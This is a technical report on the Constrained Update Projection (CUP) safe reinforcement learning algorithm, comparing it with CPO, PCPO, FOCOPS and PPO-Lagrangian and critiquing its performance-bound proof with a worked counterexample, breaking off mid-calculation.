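# Constrained Update Projection (CUP), a safe reinforcement learning algorithm

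## What problem does CUP address, and what came before it?

Constrained Update Projection (CUP) is an algorithm for safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which is a neural network here and gives the probability of each action in each state. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, and the aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost under a fixed limit. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Long Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposed CUP, in which each update first improves reward and then moves the policy back towards the cost limit.

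Researchers are interested in costs because these agents learn by trial and error, and some errors are unacceptable even once. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the example of robots that work around people and must not injure them while exploring. They propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate the problem.

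### A robot with a speed limit

In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "Ant", to walk across a plane without going too fast. The robot earns reward for making progress and, at every time step, incurs a cost equal to its speed, $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$. Other tasks attach the cost to hazards instead. In the Gather task from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a robot collects green apples and must avoid red bombs.

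The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, $\pi$ for the policy, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J^c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le b .$$

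A policy with $J^c(\pi)\le b$ is feasible. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for this report. For the Ant, Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ and $b=103.12$, a limit based on half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached after a million samples. A robot walking at a steady speed $v$ has a total discounted cost of about $100v$, so the limit corresponds to a steady speed of about 1.03.

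The constraint is fairly weak because it limits only an average over episodes. A policy that stands still in half of its episodes and runs at twice the permitted speed in the other half satisfies it. Discounting weakens it further, since a burst of speed at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same burst at the start. The constraint also applies only to the final policy, not to the hundreds of policies the agent tries during training. Those do no harm in a simulator, but they could on a physical robot.

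### Judging a new policy on old data

All the algorithms below are policy gradient methods. They run the current policy, record what happened, and nudge the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises expected reward. The useful quantity for this is the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards and $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation given that the agent takes action $a$ first. A positive advantage marks an action as better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The gradient,

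$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

makes better-than-average actions more probable and the rest less so. Cost has its own advantage $A_c$, with costs in place of rewards, and there a positive value is bad news.

Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it. The usual tool is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. A second network learns an approximate $V$, and each step then yields a residual $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which measures how much better the step went than $V$ predicted. GAE adds up the present and later residuals with shrinking weights:

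$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, trades bias against variance. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses only the first residual, so it has low variance but is biased by any error in $V$. At $\lambda=1$ the sum reduces to the rewards that the agent received, minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in $V$ then no longer bias the gradient, but the randomness of every later step enters the estimate. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because more data does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda=0.95$ for both reward and cost.

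There remains the problem of evaluating a policy that has never run. An exact formula for the gain from an old policy $\pi_k$ to a new policy $\pi$ exists:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted distribution of states that the new policy visits. The data, however, come from $d^{\pi_k}$. The way out is a surrogate, which keeps the old policy's states and reweights each recorded action by the ratio $\rho=\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$. For cost this gives the estimate

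$$J^c(\pi)\approx J^c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[\rho\,A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that surrogates of this kind match the true quantity in value and gradient at the old policy. They can be inaccurate for policies further from the old one, because an Ant that has just learned to run reaches states missing from the data collected while it was walking.

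So the new policy has to stay close to the old one, and that requires a measure of closeness. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at one state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_k)[s]=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. If the old policy chooses between two actions at 50/50 and the new one at 60/40, the divergence is about 0.02. Limits used in practice are about this size. For example, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.02 for their own algorithm and 0.01 for CPO.

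### Four earlier algorithms

**PPO-Lagrangian** is the simplest. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced for problems without a cost. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, an action with positive advantage stops contributing to the objective once it has become 20% more probable than before, so there is no incentive to push it further. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost term and adjusts the weight, the multiplier $\nu$, as training goes on:

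$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)-\nu\,\big(J^c(\pi_\theta)-b\big),\qquad \nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\alpha\,(J^c(\pi_k)-b)\big).$$

The multiplier $\nu$ rises while measured cost is above the limit and falls while cost is below it, but it reacts late. At the learning rate of $\alpha=0.01$ that Zhang and colleagues used, a cost ten units over the limit raises $\nu$ by only 0.1 per update.

Achiam and colleagues demonstrated the effect of the delay with a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian that uses the same multiplier rule. Their Ant robot had to run in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. Cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, they started $\nu$ at 1,000, which kept cost down but could greatly reduce reward.

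**Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)** is Achiam and colleagues' own answer. It maximises the reward surrogate subject to two conditions: the cost surrogate must be at most $b$, and the average KL divergence from the old policy must be at most $\delta$. The set of policies within that KL limit is the trust region. For a neural network this problem is too hard to solve directly, so CPO replaces it with an easier one. Let $\Delta=\theta-\theta_k$ be the change in parameters, $g$ and $g_c$ the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, $e=J^c(\pi_k)-b$ the current excess cost, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence (the Fisher information matrix). CPO solves

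$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+g_c^\top\Delta\le 0,\quad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta,$$

and the solution has the form $\Delta=\frac{1}{\kappa}H^{-1}(g-\nu g_c)$, where $\kappa$ is the multiplier on the KL limit. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, CPO computes $\nu$ afresh at every update, so there is no lag. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate constraints hold.

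Sometimes no step works. Inside the trust region the linear model lets cost fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\,g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c}$, and if the excess $e$ is larger than that, the problem has no solution. CPO then drops reward altogether and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost:

$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c}}\;H^{-1}g_c .$$

CPO guarantees that the new policy's cost is at most $b+\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $b$ is the cost limit and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. On the speed-limited Ant, this excess is larger than the limit unless $\epsilon_c$ is below roughly 0.07. The guarantee also applies to the original problem, but in practice CPO solves a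 linearised version.

**Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO)** splits the update in two. Tsung-Yen Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first take the best reward step inside the trust region, as if there were no cost, and then move to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised cost constraint:

$$\Delta_{1/2}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g,\qquad \Delta=\Delta_{1/2}-\max\Big(0,\frac{g_c^\top\Delta_{1/2}+e}{g_c^\top M^{-1}g_c}\Big)M^{-1}g_c .$$

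The matrix $M$ defines the distance used to find the nearest point. It is the identity for ordinary distance between parameters, or $H$ for KL divergence. If the reward step already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Because a nearest point always exists (as long as the cost gradient is not zero), PCPO needs no separate recovery rule. However, a large correction can carry the policy out of the trust region, so the worst-case bounds get looser as the starting violation grows. According to *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, PCPO's update is simpler but restores feasibility only after the reward step. Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues reported 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods over four tasks. Zhang and colleagues remarked that PCPO does not consistently beat CPO.

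**First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS)** is Zhang and colleagues' algorithm. It starts from CPO's problem but ignores the network at first and asks which probabilities would be ideal. If the old policy is feasible, the answer has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_c(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

with $Z(s)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The old probabilities shift towards actions with high reward advantage and away from costly ones. No network will match $\pi^*$ exactly, so FOCOPS fits the network to it by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ with ordinary gradient steps. It skips states where the policy has already moved too far, and stops early if the average divergence passes $\delta$. The matrix $H$ never appears.

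In theory, $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are the solutions of a further optimisation problem. Solving it is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues fixed $\kappa$ at 1.5 for the speed-limit tasks and updated $\nu$ by essentially the PPO-Lagrangian rule. FOCOPS avoids CPO's matrix, but it again relies on a multiplier that adjusts slowly.

### The two complaints behind CUP

Long Yang and colleagues object first to the approximations in CPO and PCPO. Both algorithms replace a non-convex problem, which may have many local optima, with a convex one built from linear functions and a quadratic, and no theory established how far the two problems differ. Both also need products with $H^{-1}$. For a network with ten thousand parameters, $H$ has a hundred million entries, so in practice the algorithms approximate these products with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that takes computation at every update and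 adds its own error.

The second complaint is that Lagrangian methods may pass through infeasible policies before they converge, which is dangerous wherever the agent has to act on those policies during training. Achiam and colleagues had already pointed out in 2017 that when the multiplier is learned gradually, only the policy at convergence is sure to satisfy the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the first fault hurts reward more than safety. On their six speed-limit tasks, CPO's average final cost was always under the limit, but CPO earned less reward than FOCOPS on all six (1,406 against 1,830 on the Ant). PPO-Lagrangian also finished under the limit on five of the six. The second fault concerns the middle of training, which final averages don't measure, so the spike in Achiam and colleagues' circle task is better evidence for it.

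FOCOPS had already resolved the first complaint two years before CUP. It uses only gradients, and Long Yang and colleagues class it as non-convex, but they say it still lacked theory. Zhang and colleagues estimated advantages with GAE in FOCOPS, while the bounds behind the algorithm applied to exact advantages. CUP includes GAE in both its surrogates and its bounds.

### Publication history

CUP originally stood for "Conservative Update Policy", the name Long Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) used in *CUP*, a preprint dated February 16 that listed Peking University first. By September 2022 the paper had been renamed "Constrained Update Projection", and it appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The proceedings list eight authors. Binbin Zhou and Yaodong Yang were new, and Yu Zhang of Netease Games AI Lab was no longer listed.

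The September version lists Zhejiang University first, then Peking University, Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen, Zhejiang University City College, and an institute at Peking University together with the research institute BIGAI. Long Yang, who did part of the work as a student at Zhejiang before moving to Peking University, lists both. The theory changed along with the name. The preprint claimed tighter bounds than those of CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS, whereas the conference paper claims to generalise CPO's bound.

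## How does CUP update a policy, and how does that differ from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian?

Long Yang and colleagues describe CUP both as a pair of optimisation problems, about which they prove a guarantee, and as Algorithm 1, a simpler procedure for training neural networks. The two forms handle the cost limit differently, and Algorithm 1 is much closer to PPO-Lagrangian than you would expect from the theory.

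### The two steps in theory

The reward step starts from the old policy $\pi_k$ and the data it collected, and computes an intermediate policy:

$$\pi_{k+1/2}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\hat A\big]-\alpha_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)\big]}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the usual reward surrogate, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio and $\hat A$ is the estimated reward advantage. The second term penalizes divergence from the old policy, with $\alpha_k$ setting the strength of the penalty. CPO instead imposes a hard limit $\delta$ on the divergence. This step of CUP does not use the cost limit, so the intermediate policy may well violate it.

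The projection then looks for the closest policy that meets the limit:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_\pi D(\pi,\pi_{k+1/2})\quad\text{subject to}$$

$$J^c(\pi_k)+\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\hat A_c\big]+\beta_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)\big]}\;\le\; b .$$

The distance $D$ can be KL divergence or Euclidean distance. The first two terms of the condition estimate the new policy's cost, using a factor derived from GAE where CPO uses $1/(1-\gamma)$. This estimate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from $\pi_k$, so the $\beta$ term adds a safety margin that grows with the distance. With $\beta=10$ and a divergence of 0.02, the margin is $10\sqrt{0.02}\approx1.4$, so under a limit of 25 the estimated cost must be at most about 23.6.

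PCPO has the same outline, but CUP does without its convex approximations and applies gradient descent to the surrogates as they are.

The square roots are awkward for gradient descent because they have no gradient at $\pi_k$, where the reward step begins. Close to $\pi_k$, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so its square root grows like $|x|$. A large $\beta$ causes a different problem when the old policy is already over the limit. Every small move may then increase the margin more than it reduces the cost, leaving no nearby policy that satisfies the condition. CPO has its recovery step for such cases, but CUP's theory has no equivalent.

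To solve the projection, Yang and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty with a multiplier $\nu$:

$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\;\min_\pi\;\big\{D(\pi,\pi_{k+1/2})+\nu\,\big(C(\pi)-b\big)\big\},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the left-hand side of the condition above. Their argument that the two problems are equivalent relies on convexity, which they claim when the probabilities themselves are the variables. They note in a footnote that the problem can stop being convex once the variables are the parameters of a network.

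### Algorithm 1

The practical version goes through the following steps at each update.

1. Run $\pi_k$ to collect a batch of data, which was 5,000 time steps in the paper's experiments. Average the episodes' total costs to get the measured cost $\hat J^c$.
2. Estimate the advantages $\hat A$ and $\hat A_c$ with GAE, using one value network for reward and another for cost.
3. Take gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, using reward only. The result is $\pi_{k+1/2}$.
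4. Update the multiplier: $\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\eta(\hat J^c-b)\big)$.
5. Take gradient steps to minimise the loss

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi)[s_t]+\nu\,\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\rho_t\,\hat A_{c,t}\Big].$$

6. Train the two value networks on the same batch.

Clipping replaces the $\alpha$ penalty in the reward step, and the cost step no longer includes the $\beta$ margin. As a result, a policy that has moved further from the previous one is no longer required to have a lower estimated cost.

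The multiplier rule is a bigger change. In theory, $\nu$ should rise or fall with the estimated cost of the *new* policy. Yang and colleagues argue that the new policy stays so close to the old one that its expected cost advantage is about zero. This leaves only $\hat J^c-b$, where $\hat J^c$ is estimated from the old policy's data.

As a result, no part of the update checks whether the intermediate policy breaks the limit. Suppose the old policy has a cost of 20 against a limit of 25, $\nu$ is zero, and the reward step raises the true cost to 30. The projection in the theory is meant to bring the policy back within the limit, but Algorithm 1 doesn't correct it, and the violation only shows up in the next batch. Conversely, if $\nu$ is still positive from earlier violations, the cost step keeps reducing cost even when the intermediate policy is well within the limit. The cost step is therefore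 only loosely a projection, since it applies a penalty whose strength depends on past violations.

When $\nu=0$, the loss in the cost step is just the KL divergence from the intermediate policy. The step starts at that policy, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero. The whole update is then an ordinary PPO update, apart from any small drift if the optimiser carries momentum over from the reward step.

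### One update in numbers

Take $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0.95$, $\eta=0.01$ and a limit of 25, and let $\nu$ start at zero. If the measured cost is 30, the multiplier becomes $0.01\times(30-25)=0.05$. The factor on cost is

$$\frac{1-0.99\times0.95}{1-0.99}=\frac{0.0595}{0.01}=5.95 .$$

If a recorded action has a cost advantage of 2 and the reward step has made it 10% more probable, it contributes $0.05\times5.95\times1.1\times2\approx0.65$ to the loss, before averaging over the batch. Bringing the ratio back from 1.1 to 1 would reduce this to about 0.60. Making the action even less probable would reduce it further, but the KL term penalizes such changes.

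Even a multiplier of 0.05 can change the policy substantially. Suppose the intermediate policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in some state, and their cost advantages are $+2$ and $-2$. Minimising the loss exactly would cut the probability of the costly action to about 27%. If every state were like this, the average divergence would be 0.12, six times the bound of 0.02 in the paper's settings. A rule that stopped the step at 0.02 would leave the probability at about 40%. With cost advantages of only $\pm0.2$, exact minimisation would reduce it to 47%, and the divergence would be well within the bound. So where actions differ a lot in cost, a stopping rule may matter more than the precise value of $\nu$.

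The multiplier $\nu$ rises slowly. If cost stays 5 above the limit, $\nu$ grows by 0.05 per update and takes 40 updates to reach the cap of 2 that Yang and colleagues set for CUP. At 5,000 steps per update, that is 200,000 steps, or 8% of a run of 500 updates, though cost would normally start to fall well before then. The multiplier falls just as slowly. If cost stays 5 below the limit, $\nu$ takes another 40 updates to return from 2 to zero, and in the meantime CUP keeps sacrificing reward to reduce a cost that is already within the limit.

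$\nu$ rises higher on some tasks than on others. In Yang and colleagues' plots, the axis for $\nu$ extends to about 0.4 for the Ant but to 2 for the Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. They interpret a larger $\nu$ as a sign that a safe policy is harder to find.

### Comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian

The table compares the practical form of CUP with the older algorithms CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The numbers come from the experimental settings that Yang and colleagues list.

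| | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP (Algorithm 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it approximates | Reward and cost as linear, KL divergence as quadratic; products with $H^{-1}$ by conjugate gradient | Reward and cost by surrogates; the old policy's cost sets $\nu$ | Same as PPO-Lagrangian; also drops the $\beta$ margin |
| How the constraint enters | As a condition on every step | As a penalty inside the reward objective | As a penalty in a separate step after the reward step |
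| Work per update | Conjugate gradient (up to 10 iterations per solve), then a line search (up to 10 tries) | 10 passes over the batch | 10 passes for reward and up to 10 more for cost |
| When over the limit | Looks for a step that removes the whole excess; if there is none, ignores reward and only reduces cost | Raises $\nu$ a little and keeps pursuing reward | Raises $\nu$ a little, takes a full reward step, then reduces cost |
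| Settings to tune | KL limit, damping, line search | Clipping range; learning rate and cap for $\nu$ | The same, plus any bound on KL divergence |

CUP and CPO differ most when the policy's cost is over the limit. If the excess is 5, CPO tries to remove all of it in one update, using its linear model. CUP raises $\nu$ by 0.05 and still takes a full reward step, which may push cost up further before the cost step brings it down. CPO's update depends on the accuracy of its model, though, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) remark in the benchmark paper *Safety-Gymnasium* that CPO's approximations can occasionally lead to inappropriate updates.

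CUP is simpler than CPO because it doesn't use the matrix $H$, but the two algorithms probably do a similar amount of arithmetic per update on networks as small as the paper's, which have two layers of 64 units. CPO changes the parameters once per batch, after two conjugate gradient solves and a line search, and a product with $H$ takes roughly as much computation as a couple of gradients. CUP with minibatches of 64 takes about 780 gradient steps for reward and may take as many again for cost.

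The practical version of CUP is very similar to PPO-Lagrangian. Both use PPO's clipped objective for reward, and both adjust $\nu$ by the same kind of rule, using the old policy's cost. While $\nu$ is zero, both are just PPO. When $\nu$ is positive, CUP follows the reward gradient and then the cost gradient, while PPO-Lagrangian follows a weighted sum of the two. For very small steps, these give the same result, so any real difference must come from the clipping, the KL term, the weight on cost or the extra gradient steps.

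Separating the steps could still help. In PPO-Lagrangian, every gradient step trades reward against cost, and a large $\nu$ can make the cost term outweigh the reward term. CUP always takes its full set of gradient steps on reward. Its cost step then penalizes KL divergence from the resulting policy, so it should undo no more of the reward improvement than necessary. This works only to the extent that policies close in KL divergence also earn similar rewards, which isn't always the case. Reward can fall sharply after a small change to one critical action, and may not fall at all after a large change to an unimportant one.

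To isolate the benefit of CUP's update, an experiment would need to give PPO-Lagrangian the same number of gradient steps and tune its multiplier equally well. The paper doesn't quite do this, since it caps the multiplier $\nu$ at 2 for CUP and 1 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Separating the two steps does not fix the slow multiplier. *CSPO* reports that this whole family of methods corrects too little while the multiplier is small, becomes too cautious once it has grown, and oscillates between the two. CSPO uses the same multiplier rule as CUP but adds a second term to the weight on cost. This term is proportional to the current violation and vanishes as soon as the policy is back within the limit, so part of the correction is immediate. CUP lacks this term, so Long Yang and colleagues' criticism about unsafe policies during training also applies to their own practical algorithm.

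### Which version do people run?

The paper leaves some doubt about what its experiments used. In the printed Algorithm 1, the reward step subtracts a quantity where PPO takes a minimum. That quantity doesn't depend on the new policy, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and implementing the line as written would give no clipping. The algorithm also computes the new multiplier but uses the old one in the loss, which would delay every correction by one more update, and the cost step in the worked example above would have done nothing. These are probably misprints, because the accompanying text explains PPO's clipping correctly.

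The list of settings marks the clipping coefficient as not applicable to CUP. It instead includes a temperature of 1.5 and a trust-region bound of 0.02, the same values as for FOCOPS, where the temperature is the constant $\kappa$. Neither Algorithm 1 nor the theoretical version of CUP has a temperature. Perhaps the experiments used a reward step borrowed from FOCOPS, or perhaps the entries were copied by mistake.

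The sensitivity tests don't show which of three reward steps produced the published scores. In the main text, Yang and colleagues vary $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1, depending on the task. They call it a "penalty factor" in one place and a "step-size" in another. In the appendix, they vary $\epsilon$, the clipping range. The first test suggests that the reward step used the square-root penalty, and the second suggests that it used clipping.

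Yang and colleagues' code should resolve this, but the conference paper links to one repository and the paper's page at BIGAI links to another.

OmniSafe (2023), a later open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a clearer implementation of CUP, which extends the library's PPO code. Each update adjusts $\nu$ from the average episode cost, runs the ordinary PPO update, and then makes further passes over the same data to minimise the cost loss. The implementation has no $\beta$ term, and its cost step uses the new value of $\nu$. It follows Algorithm 1 with the apparent misprints corrected.

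OmniSafe does differ from the paper in one respect: it reverses the KL divergence in the loss and uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})$. If the probabilities could take any values, the exact solution of the cost step would then be

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{k+1/2}(a|s)\,\exp\Big(-\nu\,\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\hat A_c(s,a)\Big).$$

This closely resembles the ideal policy in FOCOPS, except that it starts from the intermediate policy and has no reward term. The reversal makes only a modest difference in the two-action example, where the probability of the costly action falls to 23% instead of 27%.

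In the code, the cost step doesn't clip the probability ratio, so the loss for a costly action keeps falling until the KL term stops it. *CSPO* clips the ratio for both reward and cost. OmniSafe can optionally stop the cost step early when KL divergence passes a target, but it measures the divergence from the intermediate policy rather than the old one. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, two steps in the same direction with a divergence of 0.02 each would put the new policy about 0.08 from the old one. The reward and cost steps usually move the policy in different directions, so the total should normally be smaller, but the code doesn't limit it.

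SafePO, the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues released with their benchmark, also includes CUP. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang worked on both CUP and SafePO. The library keeps each algorithm in a single file, which makes its version of CUP easy to inspect. The benchmark paper describes CUP as a first-order method that needs no strong convex approximation. That is true of both the square-root penalty and the clipped version, so a score for "CUP" is hard to interpret without the code that produced it.

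## What do CUP's performance bounds guarantee, and does the proof hold?

Yang and colleagues tried to prove that a CUP update can push expected cost above the limit $b$ by only a bounded amount. Their proof contains an error, and a three-state example that can be worked through by hand contradicts the central theorem. The theorem holds at $\lambda=0$, where it gives CPO's existing bound, but Yang and colleagues ran CUP with $\lambda=0.95$.

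### From an exact identity to CPO's bound

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference in performance between two policies, which Yang and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford (2002). For cost, the formula averages the old policy's cost advantage $A_c$ over the new policy's states and actions and divides by $1-\gamma$. It follows from summing the residuals $\delta_t=c_t+\gamma V_c(s_{t+1})-V_c(s_t)$ along the new policy's trajectory, where $V_c$ is the old policy's expected future cost. In the discounted sum, every $V_c$ term cancels except the first, leaving the new policy's total discounted cost minus the old policy's expected total from the same starting state.

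CPO's surrogate uses the old policy's states instead, and its bound adds a penalty for the swap:

$$J^c(\pi)-J^c(\pi_k)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[A_c(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. For example, it is 0.1 between a 50/50 choice and a 60/40 one. As before, $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The penalty is large when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because one changed action can then affect the states visited for a long time afterwards.

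### Theorem 1

CUP's theory aims to bring GAE's parameter $\lambda$ into this bound. It replaces $d^{\pi}$ with a $\lambda$-weighted state distribution, built from jumps of random length. A jump covers $n$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma\lambda)(\gamma\lambda)^{n-1}$, and each jump is discounted by $\tilde\gamma=\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. The definition looks complicated, but some matrix algebra reduces it to a mixture:

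$$d^{\lambda}_{\pi}=\frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)\,\mu+(1-\lambda)\,d^{\pi}}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, about 16% of the weight goes to the starting states and 84% to the usual distribution. At $\lambda=0$ only the usual distribution is left. At $\lambda=1$ only the starting states are left, and these are the same for every policy.

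Theorem 1 bounds the difference between any two policies from both sides. For cost, the upper half is

$$J^c(\pi)-J^c(\pi_k)\le\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\sum_{t\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\lambda}_{\pi_k}}\big[\Delta_t(s)\big]+e_t\Big),$$

$$\Delta_t(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[(\rho_t-1)\,\delta_t\,\big|\,s_0=s\big],\qquad e_t=\big\|d^{\lambda}_{\pi}-d^{\lambda}_{\pi_k}\big\|_p\,\big\|\delta_{\pi,t}\big\|_q .$$

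The term $\Delta_t$ estimates, from the old policy's data, how the expected residual $t$ steps after state $s$ changes under the new policy. The error term $e_t$ accounts for using the old policy's states. Its second factor, $\delta_{\pi,t}$, lists the expected residual $t$ steps after each state when the new policy runs. Yang and colleagues allow various pairs with $1/p+1/q=1$ but use $p=1$ and $q=\infty$. The first factor is then the total absolute difference between the two policies' state distributions, and the second is the largest absolute value in the list. The upper bound adds $e_t$, and the lower bound subtracts it.

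### The error in the proof

The first half of the proof is sound. It expresses each policy's total as an exact sum over $d^{\lambda}$, subtracts one from the other, and uses Hölder's inequality to replace the new policy's distribution with the old one's, which adds an error term $e_t$.

The mistake is in equation 91 of the appendix, which uses the old policy's data to compute the new policy's expected residual after $t$ steps. It multiplies $\delta_t$ by the probability ratio $\rho_t$, which corrects for the action at time $t$ but not for the $t$ actions before it, which could have led the new policy to a different state. A correct formula needs the product $\rho_0\rho_1\cdots\rho_t$. Only the $t=0$ term is correct, and it is the only term that contributes when $\lambda=0$.

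You can see that something is wrong without finding the faulty line. When $\delta_t$ uses the old policy's true $V_c$, the two uses of $\lambda$ in the main term cancel:

$$\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\sum_{t\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^t\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\lambda}_{\pi_k}}\big[\Delta_t(s)\big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big].$$

The right-hand side is CPO's surrogate for every value of $\lambda$. The true change in cost doesn't depend on $\lambda$ either, because $\lambda$ is only a setting of the estimator. But the error term shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so Theorem 1 would prove that CPO's surrogate is exact for any two policies, however different. That would make a trust region unnecessary.

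### A three-state counterexample

Consider an example with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.95$ that has a start state, a second state and a zero-cost end state. From the start state, the old policy goes straight to the end state, except with negligible probability. The new policy always goes to the second state, where it always takes an action with a cost of 1. The old policy would take that action half the time. The episode then moves to the end state.

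The old policy's cost is practically zero. The new policy pays 1 after one step, which discounting halves, so the true increase is 0.5.

The old policy's expected future cost is 0.5 in the second state and zero elsewhere. Moving from the start to the second state therefore has a residual of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and the costly action has a residual of $1-0.5=0.5$. The exact identity gives the correct value, $0.25+0.5\times0.5=0.5$. CPO's surrogate gives only 0.25, because the old policy practically never visits the second state and its data cannot show what the new policy does there.

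For Theorem 1, the remaining quantities are:

- The factor $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)$ is $0.525/0.5=1.05$.
- Both $\lambda$-weighted distributions put $20/21$ of their weight on the start. The old policy has the remaining $1/21$ on the end state, while the new policy divides it equally between the second state and the end. The total absolute difference is $1/21$.
- The largest expected residual is 0.5 at $t=0$ (in the second state) and 0.5 at $t=1$ (one step after the start). It is zero from $t=2$ onwards.

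The error terms therefore add up to

$$1.05\times\tfrac{1}{21}\times0.5\times(1+0.475)\approx0.037 .$$

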